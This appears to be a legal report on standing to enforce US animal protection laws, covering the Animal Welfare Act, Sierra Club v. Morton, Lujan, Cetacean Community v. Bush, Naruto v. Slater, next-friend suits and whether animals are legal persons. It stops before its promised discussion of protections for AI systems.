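# Standing to enforce animal protection laws in court, and who could enforce protections for AI systems

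## Who enforces an animal protection law, and what a court requires of a plaintiff

Animal protection laws are statutes that forbid certain treatment of animals or set minimum standards for their care. In the United States, public officials are in charge of enforcing most of them. A private person or group that sues must first show standing, which means being entitled to bring that claim before that court. Courts have dismissed many suits about animals for lack of standing, before any judge considered how the animals were living.

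If a roadside zoo keeps a monkey alone in a bare cage, in breach of the federal rules on housing primates, the obvious candidates to go to court are the monkey, a visitor distressed by the sight, an advocacy group that campaigns against such zoos, the United States Department of Agriculture (USDA), which licenses the zoo, and the local prosecutor. *Standing on their own four legs* (Smith, 1999), a law review note, describes a similar real case. Marc Jurnove, a rescue worker, went nine times to a game farm on Long Island, where he found primates in cages out of sight of one another and squirrel monkeys next to adult bears. He complained to the USDA, whose inspectors repeatedly found no violation, and he eventually sued the department in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Glickman*.

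### What the statutes protect, and who enforces them

The Animal Welfare Act (AWA), which Congress passed in 1966, covers monkeys. *Federal Statutes Protecting Domesticated and Captive Animals* (Ward, 2021), a survey for Congress's research service, describes a scheme of licences and minimum standards for certain warm-blooded animals in research, exhibition and the pet trade. The Act excludes laboratory-bred rats, mice and birds, and most farm animals. Congress left most of the standards to the Secretary of Agriculture but set a few itself, including a requirement for a physical environment adequate to promote the psychological well-being of primates.

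The USDA enforces the AWA and has delegated the work to its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). The Act allows fines of up to $10,000 for each violation, and the Secretary can ask a court for an injunction where a zoo is putting animals' health in serious danger. Knowing violations by an exhibitor are crimes, and under the official text in govinfo's *Title 7—Agriculture*, the department's own lawyers may prosecute them. Ward points out that the Act has no citizen suit provision, a clause that would let members of the public sue violators. Under the penalties section, as explained in PolicyRisk's *Title 7, §2149*, the USDA must give a zoo notice and a hearing before fining it, and the zoo then has 60 days to appeal to a court. A visitor who thinks the fine is too small, or who questions why there was none, has no matching right.

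The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 would not protect the monkey, because it covers only livestock. It requires slaughterhouses to make the animals insensible to pain before anyone shackles, hoists or cuts them, with an exception for religious slaughter. The USDA enforces this law too, through its inspectors in the plants.

The Endangered Species Act of 1973, by contrast, has a citizen suit provision. The Departments of the Interior and Commerce administer the Act, but a private plaintiff may also be able to sue the zoo directly, though only if the monkey belongs to a listed species. The Act forbids anyone to "take" an animal of an endangered species, which includes harassing or harming it, and Ward notes that a zoo can be liable for what it does to the animals in its own cages. However, regulations exempt many captive-bred animals from many of the Act's prohibitions.

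Finally, every state has criminal laws against cruelty, which usually cover serious neglect as well as violence. Police, animal control officers and local prosecutors enforce them. Whether keeping an animal alone in a clean but empty cage is prosecuted as cruelty depends on the wording of the state's statute and the prosecutor's willingness to take the case. A visitor can report the zoo, but she ordinarily cannot make the prosecutor bring charges.

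Protection for a common monkey in a roadside zoo depends almost entirely on the USDA. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Enforcement of the Animal Welfare Act* (2025) reports that in March 2025 APHIS had 115 animal care inspectors and supervisors, down from 130 the year before, for about 17,500 licensees and registrants. In the 2024 fiscal year it began 209 enforcement actions, which led to 134 official warnings. Settlements and administrative orders brought a little over $1 million in penalties, and 16 businesses had their licences suspended or revoked. Low penalties do not by themselves prove weak enforcement, since some facilities correct problems after an inspection. But the department's own inspector general examined a set of dog breeders and found violations at 80% of them, and found that APHIS had not inspected 95% of the breeders in line with its own risk-based system.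 Findings like these are a large part of why outsiders want to bring cases themselves.

### Four questions that a court may ask

A court may require four things of one of these outsiders. The plaintiff must be a legal person, meaning an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties of its own. The plaintiff must have suffered an injury in fact, which the defendant caused and a ruling would probably remedy. A statute must let this kind of plaintiff sue. If the plaintiff is challenging an official decision, it must be one that courts may review. A plaintiff who fails to meet any one of these requirements loses.

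The candidates for enforcing the law at the zoo face different obstacles. The monkey has the most direct injury, but the law does not ordinarily count animals as persons, and the statutes do not clearly authorize them to sue. The whales and dolphins in *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004) lost on the second ground. The visitor is a person and may have an injury, but she cannot sue the zoo under the AWA. She has to sue the USDA instead, under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which allows people harmed by a federal agency's unlawful action to ask a court to set it aside. The department will probably reply that the law leaves such choices to its discretion, so a court cannot review them. An incorporated advocacy group is also a legal person, but it usually has trouble showing that it has suffered an injury itself, beyond wanting the monkey moved. The USDA and the prosecutor face none of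 these obstacles because enforcing the law is their job, but they may decline to do it.

A recent case shows how many obstacles a plaintiff can face. In *Rise for Animals v. Gary Washington* (2025), two advocacy groups challenged a USDA policy of lighter inspections for laboratories that hold a private accreditation. The government argued that the groups lacked standing and, in the alternative, that they had sued too late, that the policy was not a final agency action, that the law left the matter to the agency's discretion, and that the complaint stated no valid claim. The trial court agreed that the groups lacked standing and held, in the alternative, that the policy was not a final agency action. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit affirmed for lack of standing in an unpublished opinion, which does not bind later panels. Neither court decided whether the lighter inspections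 were lawful.

Judges and commentators use the word "standing" for several of these questions, which makes them harder to follow. Smith, for instance, writes of "constitutional" standing, which concerns injury, and "prudential" standing, which concerns whether the plaintiff's interest falls within the "zone of interests" that the statute protects. In this report, "Article III standing" means the constitutional minimum, after the part of the Constitution that confines federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", and "statutory standing" means the legislature's permission to sue. Congress can grant that permission by amending the statute, but under two Supreme Court decisions, twenty years apart, it cannot make up for a missing injury merely by declaring that everyone may sue.

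### Sierra Club v. Morton

In 1969 the Forest Service approved a plan by Walt Disney's company for a $35 million ski resort in Mineral King, a valley next to Sequoia National Park in California's Sierra Nevada. The plan included room for 14,000 visitors a day and a new road through the park. The Sierra Club, a conservation organisation with about 78,000 members, sued under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) to stop the resort. The APA allows suits by a person "adversely affected or aggrieved" by agency action, and the club claimed standing based on its long-held special interest in conserving parks and forests.

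In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the club by four votes to three. The majority accepted that damage to scenery and wildlife can be an injury in fact, even when many people share it. But the party seeking review must be "himself among the injured", and the club had not said that any of its members visited the valley at issue. The club left this out deliberately because it wanted a ruling that an expert organisation could represent the public. A brief from other conservation groups told the Court that the club ran regular camping trips there, but the club expressly declined to rely on them. The majority held that an "interest in a problem" is not enough, however longstanding the interest or well qualified the organisation. Otherwise, the majority saw no objective ground for turning away a smaller or newer group, or any individual with the same concern.

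The holding is narrower than it sounds. The majority left the club free to ask the trial court for permission to amend its complaint. It also said that a plaintiff who has shown an injury of his own may go on to argue for the public interest. So one affected hiker could have argued the whole case about the valley, and one affected visitor might be able to do the same for the monkey. The decision was also more about the wording of the APA than about the Constitution. Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Decides the Mineral King Case* (1972) criticized the opinion at the time for avoiding the major constitutional issues and for being imprecise about the individual harm it required. In a footnote, the majority suggested that Congress can decide who may sue in an otherwise proper dispute.

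Justice Douglas, dissenting, would have let the valley sue in its own name, with people who know it well speaking for it. He pointed out that ships and corporations are already parties to lawsuits, so the law does not generally require a plaintiff to be a human being.

### Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife

Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court based the injury rule on the Constitution in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the Interior or Commerce Department to ensure that the projects they fund are not likely to jeopardise a listed species. A 1978 regulation applied that duty to projects abroad, but a 1986 regulation withdrew it for projects in foreign countries. Defenders of Wildlife and other groups sued to restore the 1978 interpretation.

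Justice Scalia's opinion for the Court set out the test that federal courts still apply, in three parts:

- The plaintiff must have an injury in fact, which is concrete, affects the plaintiff in a personal and individual way, and has happened or is imminent.
- The injury must be fairly traceable to the conduct complained of, and not to the independent choice of someone outside the case.
- It must be likely, and not merely speculative, that a favourable decision would redress the injury.

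The plaintiff has to prove each part, and the standard rises as the case goes on. General allegations may be enough at the start. By summary judgment, when a court decides whether a trial is needed, the plaintiff must produce sworn statements of specific facts.

Defenders of Wildlife lost at that stage, despite statements from two members. Joyce Kelly had seen the Nile crocodile's habitat in Egypt in 1986 and feared that American involvement in work on the Aswan High Dam would harm it. Amy Skilbred had visited Sri Lanka in 1981, and an American agency was helping to fund a development project there in elephant and leopard habitat. Both intended to return. When a lawyer asked Skilbred when she would go, she said that she did not know, that there was a civil war, and that it would not be next year. The majority held that such "some day" intentions, without concrete plans, do not make an injury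 imminent.

The groups also argued that anyone with an interest in seeing or studying an endangered animal, anywhere in the world, suffers when a project threatens the species. Scalia replied that on this theory a person who goes to see the elephants in the Bronx Zoo could sue over a project in Sri Lanka. But in the same passage he called it clear that someone who observes or works with a *particular* animal faces perceptible harm if a federal decision threatens that animal. This part of the opinion helps the zoo visitor most, because she has watched this monkey and can name the day she is coming back. However, Scalia was writing about an animal that "will no longer exist", and the monkey will still be in its cage. A court had yet to decide whether seeing an animal in bad conditions is the same kind of injury.

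The visitor faces another difficulty because she must sue the USDA rather than the zoo. A person whom the government regulates can usually show harm and remedy easily. It is substantially harder for someone who complains that the government has failed to regulate somebody else, since the result depends on how that third party would react. The visitor must therefore show that the zoo would probably treat the monkey better if the USDA did what she says the law demands. That seems likely when the zoo needs a federal licence to open. In *Lujan*, four of the justices also concluded that the plaintiffs had not shown that a ruling would probably help, because the agencies paying for the projects were not parties to the suit and American money made up less than a tenth of the funding in Sri Lanka.

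The most far-reaching part of *Lujan* concerns citizen suits. The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue to stop a violation, and the lower court had read this as giving everyone a right to have the government follow the proper procedure. The majority rejected that reading, holding that Congress may not turn the public's general interest in lawful administration into an individual right that anyone can take to court, at least in suits against the government. This considerably narrowed whatever room the 1972 footnote had left to Congress. Justice Kennedy, whose vote the majority needed along with Justice Souter's, preserved some of that room. He thought Congress could define new injuries and chains of causation if it identified the injury and connected it to the class of people who may sue. Adding a citizen suit provision to the AWA, which Smith hoped *Glickman* would encourage, would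 therefore remove one obstacle, but plaintiffs would still have to satisfy the injury rule.

### Why have such a rule?

In *Lujan*, the U.S. Supreme Court relied mainly on the separation of powers. The Constitution requires the President to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. The majority reasoned that if anybody could sue over any official lapse, judges would become permanent supervisors of the executive, even if Congress had authorized the suits. Kennedy added that courts make better decisions when the plaintiff has something real to lose, because such a plaintiff brings an actual dispute with actual facts rather than what may be only an abstract argument. The 1972 majority had made a more modest claim, calling the rule a "rough attempt" to leave the choice to sue with people who have a direct stake.

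Animal lawyers' main complaint, which Smith shares, is that the inquiry centres on injuries to human beings rather than to the animals. The regulation is meant to address the monkey's isolation, but the court considers that isolation only so far as it upsets a person who sees it. The test can look arbitrary even as a measure of human injury. Kennedy conceded that it may seem trivial to make two women buy airline tickets before a court will hear them. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result in *Lujan* for a different reason, thought that people who care about a species are injured when the animals die, regardless of when they next planned to visit. He compared this to a death in the family, which hurts relatives regardless of when they next planned to meet.

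In 1972, Douglas had instead challenged the assumption that the executive will enforce the law. He wrote that agencies are not corrupt but drift towards the industries they regulate. The standard reply is that Congress should fix a lax agency. That reply was stronger before *Lujan*, which took away Congress's simplest fix, which was to let anyone sue. But the standing rule shuts out far fewer cases than its critics sometimes imply. The Sierra Club needed only one member who hiked in the valley, and it had many such members.

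How much harm the standing rule does seems to depend on whether anyone is there to see the animal. The roadside zoo sells tickets, so a visitor can usually say that she saw the monkey and means to return. If the same monkey were kept under the same rules in a laboratory closed to the public, the breach would be just as serious and the monkey would be no better off, but there would be no visitors. Unless an employee was willing to sue, the USDA may be the only party able to bring a case.

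## Whether an animal can sue in its own name under a federal statute

If a monkey in a closed laboratory could sue in its own name, the case would not need a human visitor as plaintiff. Lawyers have been trying to bring such cases for about fifty years. *Animal Plaintiffs* (Liebman, 2024) lists at least thirty-five American lawsuits that named animals as parties, among them a horse, five orcas and a species of Hawaiian crow. Some of these are petitions for habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, and they depend on whether an animal is a legal person. In the endangered-species cases, a conservation group usually sued alongside the animal. A federal court can hear a case if one plaintiff has standing, so the judges rarely had any reason to decide whether the animal had standing too.

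### The Palila remark

In 1978 a Sierra Club lawyer filed a suit under the Endangered Species Act in the name of the Palila, a small yellow songbird that lives only on the slopes of Mauna Kea in Hawaii. Feral sheep and goats were destroying its habitat. The Sierra Club, two Audubon societies and one individual were also plaintiffs. In 1988, in a later appeal in the same dispute, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, wrote that the Palila "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right".

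Lower courts disagreed about how much weight to give this. In 1995, courts in California and Florida relied on it to hold that the Act gives animals standing. A court in Hawaii had already reached the opposite conclusion in *Hawaiian Crow v. Lujan* (1991), where the plaintiffs included a species with an estimated 21 birds left. Liebman treats this as the first case to address the question directly. The judge removed the crow from the suit because a bird is neither a "person" under the Act nor an infant or incompetent person, for whom the federal rules of procedure allow a representative. The Audubon societies remained as plaintiffs.

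### Cetacean Community v. Bush

In 2002 Lanny Sinkin, a lawyer in Hilo, Hawaii, filed a case whose only plaintiff was the "Cetacean Community", his name for all the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. The Ninth Circuit called him their "self-appointed attorney" in *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004).

The case was about a Navy sonar for finding quiet submarines at long range. Underwater transmitters send out loud, low-frequency pulses that can travel hundreds of miles, and hydrophones pick up the echoes. Sinkin alleged that the pulses damaged the animals' tissues and disrupted their feeding and mating. The government itself acknowledged, in an analysis published with its sonar regulations, that human-made noise can mask the sounds marine mammals need to hear and can permanently reduce their hearing. Intense noise can also cause minor to severe bleeding.

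Those regulations covered peacetime training and testing. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had challenged them in a separate suit and won a permanent injunction restricting the sonar in waters rich in marine life. Sinkin challenged the sonar's use in wartime or under heightened threat, which the regulations did not cover. He asked the court to order the President and the Secretary of Defense to consult the fisheries service under the Endangered Species Act, apply for authorization under the Marine Mammal Protection Act, and prepare an environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act. He also asked for a ban on the sonar until they had done so.

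Sinkin argued that the Palila remark settled the question of standing under the Endangered Species Act. A three-judge panel must follow the holdings of earlier panels, so he would have been right if the remark was a holding. The court asked for briefs on whether a larger group of its judges should take the case to overrule the remark, and a majority of the judges voted against doing so. The panel then decided that there was nothing to overrule because the remark was dictum, a statement that the earlier court did not need for its decision and that does not bind later judges. It called the remarks about the Palila "little more than rhetorical flourishes". Nobody had ever disputed the bird's standing, and the human plaintiffs' standing was enough to give the court jurisdiction. Immediately after the remark in the 1988 opinion, the court had also written that the Sierra Club and others sued on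 the bird's behalf.

After setting aside the Palila case, Judge William Fletcher, writing for the panel, considered whether the Constitution bars animals from suing in federal court. He found nothing in the text of Article III that limits lawsuits to human beings. Suits can be brought in the name of an infant or a trust, or of the ships and corporations that Justice Douglas had mentioned in 1972, even though none of them can act in court as a competent adult does. Fletcher saw no reason why Congress could not also authorize a suit in the name of an animal.

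In this short part of the opinion, Fletcher quoted the three-part test of injury, cause and remedy but never applied it to the whales. He could have done so easily, since bleeding is a concrete injury, the sonar was the alleged cause, and banning the sonar would stop the injury. Instead, he wrote only that Congress *could* authorize such a suit, and that wording later caused trouble.

He then asked whether Congress had done so, taking the statutes one at a time. The full opinion in *Cetacean Community v. Bush* is on FindLaw.

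The Endangered Species Act was the whales' best chance, because it lets "any person" sue. It defines a person as an individual, corporation, partnership, trust, association or other private entity, various government bodies, or "any other entity subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Read alone, that last phrase might cover a whale in American waters. Fletcher quoted it but did not discuss it on its own, and relied instead on the design of the Act. He wrote that animals are "the protected rather than the protectors", since Congress had defined "fish or wildlife" separately, to include any member of the animal kingdom, and had let persons sue to protect wildlife.

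The APA offers a second route, including for statutes that have no citizen suit provision. Courts apply its zone-of-interests test generously, and a whale's interest in keeping its hearing seems clearly to fall within the zone of a law about marine mammals. But the APA's definition of "person" lists individuals, partnerships, corporations, associations and public or private organisations. Fletcher held that the test helps to decide *which* persons may sue and does not expand that definition.

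The whales' claims under the other two statutes also failed, because both depended on the APA and the whales were not persons under it. The Marine Mammal Protection Act forbids anyone to harass, hunt, capture or kill a marine mammal without a permit. It lets permit applicants and their opponents go to court over a permit, but does not provide for suits to force someone to apply for one. The Ninth Circuit had allowed people with conservationist, aesthetic, recreational or economic interests to bring such suits, but only through the APA. The National Environmental Policy Act, which requires impact statements for major federal actions affecting the "human environment", has no provision on who may sue, so claims under it also had to go through the APA.

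Sinkin also argued that because the APA counts an "association" as a person, the whales might be able to sue as a group even if no single whale could. Fletcher rejected this for two reasons. An association that sues for its members needs members who could have sued on their own, and the whales could not. An association can also sue over harm to itself, but nothing in the complaint showed that the world's cetaceans had formed one. He cited a legal dictionary that defines an association as a gathering of people for a common purpose.

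The panel dismissed the suit because these statutes gave the whales no right to sue, not because the court lacked jurisdiction. It adopted the conclusion of a 1993 case about Kama, a dolphin the New England Aquarium had transferred to the Navy. That conclusion was that if Congress and the President had wanted to let animals sue, they "could, and should, have said so plainly".

### Naruto v. Slater

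Fourteen years later the same court applied this reasoning to a copyright claim over photographs. In 2011 Naruto, a crested macaque living in a reserve on Sulawesi, Indonesia, allegedly took several pictures of himself with a camera that the photographer David Slater had left unattended. Slater published them in a book that named him and a company as the copyright owners, but one caption said the monkey had pressed the shutter button. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued for copyright infringement on Naruto's behalf in 2015. Antje Engelhardt, who had studied Sulawesi's macaques for over a decade and had known Naruto since his birth, joined the suit but withdrew during the appeal.

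All three judges in the Ninth Circuit's *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) thought *Cetacean Community* was wrong about Article III, but Judge Carlos Bea, writing for two of them, held that it bound the panel. Fletcher had written in the earlier case that Article III "does not compel the conclusion" that an animal's suit is not a proper case. Bea reasoned that if nothing in Article III requires courts to turn animals away, an animal cannot lack standing merely because it is an animal. Naruto claimed to have lost money through the infringement, and a declaration that he owned the pictures would remedy that loss.

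Bea understated how much a monkey's lost royalties differ from physical harm to whales and dolphins. A dolphin can lose its hearing whether or not any statute protects it, but a monkey can lose royalties only if the law lets it own a copyright, which was the question in dispute. Bea answered that courts have always heard claims about property as well as bodily harm.

Naruto, the macaque in *Naruto v. Slater*, lost under the Copyright Act. Judge Bea read *Cetacean Community* as setting a simple rule that animals may sue under a federal statute only if it plainly grants them that right. He said the earlier decision had not depended on the word "person". That account is doubtful, because Judge Fletcher's opinion in *Cetacean Community* works through one definition after another. Bea's reading also makes the law stricter, since it excludes animals under any statute that does not mention them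 as plaintiffs, while Fletcher's approach at least let a lawyer look for a statute with a looser definition.

PETA objected that the Copyright Act does not expressly authorize corporations to sue either, yet they often do. Bea replied that the Supreme Court has long treated corporations as persons, and that humans form and own them. He also pointed to the Act's rules on inheritance, which refer to an author's children, widow or widower and so imply that an author is human.

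The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *En Banc Review Requested in "Monkey Selfie" Copyright Case* reports that a request for review by a larger panel followed. In 2024 Liebman still described animals' constitutional standing as settled law in the Ninth Circuit. So in the western states that circuit covers, an animal can have constitutional standing but no statute to sue under.

### Next friends

Sinkin called himself the whales' lawyer. PETA claimed a more formal role as Naruto's next friend, someone a court allows to sue on behalf of a party that cannot act for itself. That party remains the plaintiff, and the next friend only conducts the case.

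The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's in *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990). Ronald Simmons, who had been sentenced to death for two sets of murders, refused to appeal, and Jonas Whitmore, another death row prisoner, tried to appeal for him as his next friend. Under *Whitmore*, a next friend must explain why the real party cannot appear, for example because of mental incapacity or lack of access to a court, and must be truly dedicated to that party's best interests. The Court also noted a suggestion that a next friend needs a significant relationship with the party, which the Ninth Circuit treats as a requirement. Whitmore failed the first requirement because a hearing had shown that Simmons was competent and meant his refusal, so nobody else could appeal against his wishes.

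Without these limits, someone whose only interest was in seeing the law obeyed could avoid the injury rule by claiming to be a next friend. In 1972, for example, the Sierra Club could have sued as the valley's next friend without identifying a member who hiked there.

The relationship requirement can work badly even for people. Harman-Heath (2020) describes an American citizen whom the government held in Iraq as an enemy combatant, without the lawyer he had asked for. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tried to sue as his next friend, the government objected that the ACLU had no significant relationship with him. The ACLU lacked one only because the government was keeping his name secret. In *Sam M. Ex Rel. Elliott v. Carcieri*, a suit for foster children in Rhode Island, the defendants also argued that the proposed next friends had no significant relationship with the children,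 and the trial court held hearings on whether the next friends were fit to represent them.

In all these cases, though, the party has or will have some say. A judge could question Simmons, the detainee had asked for a lawyer, and a foster child will grow up and may complain about what people did in her name. An animal cannot choose its next friend, give instructions, turn down a settlement or dismiss the lawyer. It easily meets the incapacity requirement, but a court cannot ask it whether the next friend is loyal. The court must then judge loyalty mostly from the relationship, and the person closest to the animal is often its owner or keeper, who may well be the defendant.

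In some cases, one person is a better candidate for next friend than others. Engelhardt had a plausible claim to know Naruto, whereas PETA alleged no closer tie to him than to any other animal. *The Civil Implications of Animal Welfare Statutes* suggests that when an owner has abused or neglected an animal, its new owner is the obvious person to sue on its behalf. Whales in the open ocean have no such person, so a strict relationship test would leave them without a next friend. Without the test, however, any lawyer could claim to represent them.

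Bea's opinion rejected PETA as Naruto's next friend on two grounds. PETA had no significant relationship with Naruto, and in any case no federal law allows a next friend for an animal. The only sources of authority for next friends were the habeas corpus statute and Rule 17(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers "a minor or an incompetent person", and the majority thought only Congress should extend that authority.

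The judges also sharply criticised PETA's loyalty to Naruto. After oral argument went badly, PETA settled with Slater and joined him in asking the court to drop the appeal and set aside the lower court's ruling. Slater agreed to give a quarter of his earnings from the book to charities protecting the macaques' habitat. Naruto was not a party to the settlement and, unlike a competent client, could not change lawyers in response. The majority concluded that PETA had abandoned his claims to avoid a precedent that would hurt the organisation, and had used him as an "unwitting pawn in its ideological goals".

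The majority still decided the case, although PETA did not qualify as Naruto's next friend. It reasoned that a court must ensure that an incompetent party is adequately protected but can do so without a next friend, for instance by appointing a lawyer. Competent counsel had argued Naruto's side, so PETA's failure did not defeat his own constitutional standing. Judge N. R. Smith disagreed. He thought that a court has no jurisdiction over a suit brought by an unqualified next friend, and that the majority's cases involved people who had sued for themselves or been sued. He added that a judgment prevents the same party from bringing the same claim again, so a self-appointed next friend who argues badly can keep a better one from bringing it later. His view of jurisdiction seems closer to *Whitmore*, where the lack of a proper next friend ended the case.

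### The Colombian hippos

In October 2021, a federal magistrate judge in Ohio granted a request made in the name of animals. The applicant was the "Community of Hippopotamuses Living in the Magdalena River", descendants of hippos that the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar brought to Colombia. Lawyers wanted testimony from two witnesses in the United States for a Colombian lawsuit about the hippos. A federal statute, section 1782 of title 28, lets a court order testimony for use in a foreign case when an "interested person" applies.

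The Animal Legal Defense Fund (ALDF), whose lawyer had helped bring the application, announced that an American court had recognized animals as legal persons for the first time. In Above the Law's *Hungry Hungry Legally Recognized Persons* (2021), ALDF's director, Stephen Wells, presented the order as an answer to courts' failure to recognize animals' rights. ALDF's claim has a respectable argument behind it: only an interested person can use section 1782, and the hippos used it successfully, so the court must have counted them as interested persons.

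The order itself gives the argument almost no support. *Community of Hippopotamuses Living in the Magdalena River v. Ministerio de Ambiente* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, consists of three short paragraphs that grant the application, authorize the subpoenas and keep the case open for enforcing them. It gives no reasons and does not use the words "interested person" or mention personhood. The application was *ex parte*, meaning the judge heard from one side only, so nobody had argued that a hippo cannot apply. A sceptical commentary, Mondaq's *hippos are legally people actually not so much*, calls the decision perfunctory. Judges of the same court do write reasons when they see a difficulty. Earlier that year, in *In re* (2021), another magistrate judge there took 25 pages to refuse an *ex parte* application by the Republic of Turkey under the same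 section.

The hippo order should be treated as nonbinding, as the Palila remark was, because a court that assumes an undisputed point has not decided it. Even on the most generous reading, the order would only let animals seek evidence for a foreign case. It would not let them sue under any American law that protects them.

### The argument against animal plaintiffs

The opinions and the commentary on them contain an argument with four premises:

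1. A federal plaintiff needs an injury of its own, and animals have no interests that a court can recognize.
2. Congress decides who may sue under a federal statute, and it has authorized persons, not animals.
3. A plaintiff that cannot conduct its own case needs a lawful representative, and no rule provides one for an animal.
4. Even if a rule did, nobody could check whether the representative was serving the animal or using it.

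The claim that animals have no recognizable interests looks weakest. The *Naruto* majority accepted it but could not rule on that basis. Liebman imagines a branch of the military running loud tests day and night beside a housing estate, until the residents can hardly eat, talk or mate. Everyone would agree that the residents were injured, and he sees no reason why the same harm to whales should not count. A defender of the claim can reply that the injury must be to a *legally protected* interest, and that animal laws protect the interests people have in animals. Some laws do fit that description, but it is a strained reading of a rule about the psychological well-being of a caged primate.

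Critics of the rules on representation usually point to children, corporations and ships, all of which sue through somebody else. Reason's *Cocaine Hippos, Monkey Copyrights, and a Horse Named Justice* adds civil forfeiture, where the government proceeds against a piece of property as the defendant. These examples show that a plaintiff need not be able to speak or give instructions, but not that animals already have a representative. Judge Smith noted that corporations and ships never use next friends, because they have officers or owners to act for them. Children can sue through a representative under Rule 17(c), but the rule's wording and history concern human beings. Liebman answers that judges should read the rule more broadly or use their inherent power to appoint a guardian, and that the rule-makers could amend it. Amending the rule is the safest option, since courts have so far refused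 to extend the existing rules to animals. In 2022 an Oregon appeals court also found no procedure in state law for suing on behalf of a neglected horse.

Judge Smith's main worry was accountability. He wrote that people can guess what other people want, but nobody knows whether a monkey wants to own copyrights. This point is good against PETA's lawsuit but much weaker against Sinkin's, because we can reasonably suppose that whales don't want to bleed. How far a stranger can speak for an animal seems to depend on the claim. There will be hard cases in between, such as whether an elderly elephant is better off staying in a familiar zoo or moving to a sanctuary, and a next friend's own beliefs could easily decide them. Court supervision would help, though the *Naruto* judges saw the problem with PETA's settlement only after the appeal had been argued.

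The courts relied chiefly on the premise about Congress. It was the basis for the decisions in *Cetacean Community*, *Naruto* and the dolphin case, and half of the reasoning about the Hawaiian crow. It is hard to fault as an account of present law, at least for statutes that define "person" and leave animals out, but it gives Congress no reason to keep the law that way. *Can We Stand for It?* (Burke 2004) proposed adding a provision to the Endangered Species Act that would let animals sue, represented by next friends. Such a provision might fit *Lujan* better than an ordinary citizen suit does, because the plaintiff would be the injured animal, and no person would have to show injury through concrete plans to visit it.

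Judge Smith had "grave doubts" that Congress could create a new kind of next-friend suit for animals, because next-friend suits for children and prisoners are older than the Constitution. Congress can do so under *Cetacean Community*, which binds courts in the western states, but the question is open elsewhere. The *Naruto* majority knew of no other decision that had given animals constitutional standing.

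## Whether an animal is a legal person

The whales in *Cetacean Community* and the macaque in *Naruto* lost because of the wording of federal statutes. Lawyers for other animals have asked state courts, where judges still make part of the law, to recognize a horse, an elephant or a chimpanzee as a legal person.

### Protection, rights and standing

A legal person can hold rights or duties of its own, so legal protection alone does not make something a legal person. A law may forbid an owner to demolish a historic house, but the owner owes that duty to the public, and the house has no rights. An owner's duty to feed a horse might also be owed to the public. Or it might be owed to the horse, in which case the horse holds a right and is, to that extent, a legal person.

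Holding a right is also different from having standing to enforce it. In *Cetacean Community*, Judge Fletcher wrote that animals have many legal rights, some backed by criminal penalties, but held that the whales could not sue. In *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo accepts that a being can have a right but lack standing in a particular case, though he thinks a right that could never give its holder standing in any case would not be a right. Whether the whales' rights meet that test depends on whether "could" includes changes to the law, since Congress could pass a statute letting them sue.

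People also disagree about whether personhood is all or nothing. Some think a court that calls an elephant a person gives her most of the rights that human beings have. Others see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that the law can grant one at a time. Corporations fit the bundle view. They can own property and sue, but the majority in the New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022) pointed out that they cannot use habeas corpus, because nobody can hold a corporation in custody. The majority meant this as a reason not to compare elephants with corporations, but it also shows that an entity can be a person for one purpose and not for another.

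Sebo keeps the two categories of person and nonperson but counts anything with even one right or duty as a person. The content and strength of a person's rights can then vary with its interests. The law already treats adults and children as persons without making children pay taxes or adults go to school. Some scholars would add a middle category of "quasi-persons", and Sebo notes that France and the United Kingdom already classify animals in roughly this way. He doubts that the category helps much, because quasi-persons with rights that reflect their interests would be persons under another name, and those without such rights would be nonpersons.

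Some existing laws look like small parts of the bundle of rights that comes with legal personhood. New York lets an owner set up a trust for a pet and lets a divorce court consider a pet's best interests. Oregon courts have counted animals as "victims" under a statute that allows a separate conviction for each victim. None of these rules required a decision that an animal was a person, and the Oregon courts expressly limited the scope of their rulings.

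### A neglected horse

*Justice v. Vercher* (2022), decided by the Oregon Court of Appeals, is the closest test of whether a cruelty statute gives a mistreated animal a legal claim. In March 2017 a neighbour persuaded Gwendolyn Vercher to call a vet for her horse, Shadow. He was 300 pounds underweight and could hardly walk, and he had lice and a frostbite injury that will probably require a partial amputation. Vercher gave him up to a rescue organisation, and he was renamed Justice. She pleaded guilty to first-degree animal neglect and agreed to repay the cost of his care up to 6 July 2017.

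Kim Mosiman, who ran the rescue organisation, sued in the horse's name for the cost of his care after that date and for his pain and suffering. The claim was for negligence *per se*, in which a plaintiff relies on the defendant's breach of a statute meant to protect the plaintiff's class from the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered. Matthew Liebman presented the appeal for the Animal Legal Defense Fund and later argued for wider access to the courts in an article on animal plaintiffs.

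The case avoided most of the usual difficulties with standing. Vercher had admitted the crime, the injuries were obvious, and money would pay for treatment. Mosiman had cared for the horse for over a year, so she had the kind of relationship with him that PETA didn't have with Naruto. The main remaining question was whether a horse could be a plaintiff.

Mosiman argued that a person is any entity with legally protected rights to whom others owe a duty of care. Oregon law requires anyone in charge of an animal to give it minimum care, so in her view the animal has a right to that care and is a person. The court rejected this argument, holding that the common law, the law judges develop through their decisions, recognizes as persons only human beings and entities that humans create, such as corporations. The legislature had defined "animal" as a category of nonhuman beings and had not made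 animals legal entities. The court also held that the duty of minimum care only limits what people may do with a special kind of property and does not give the horse a right.

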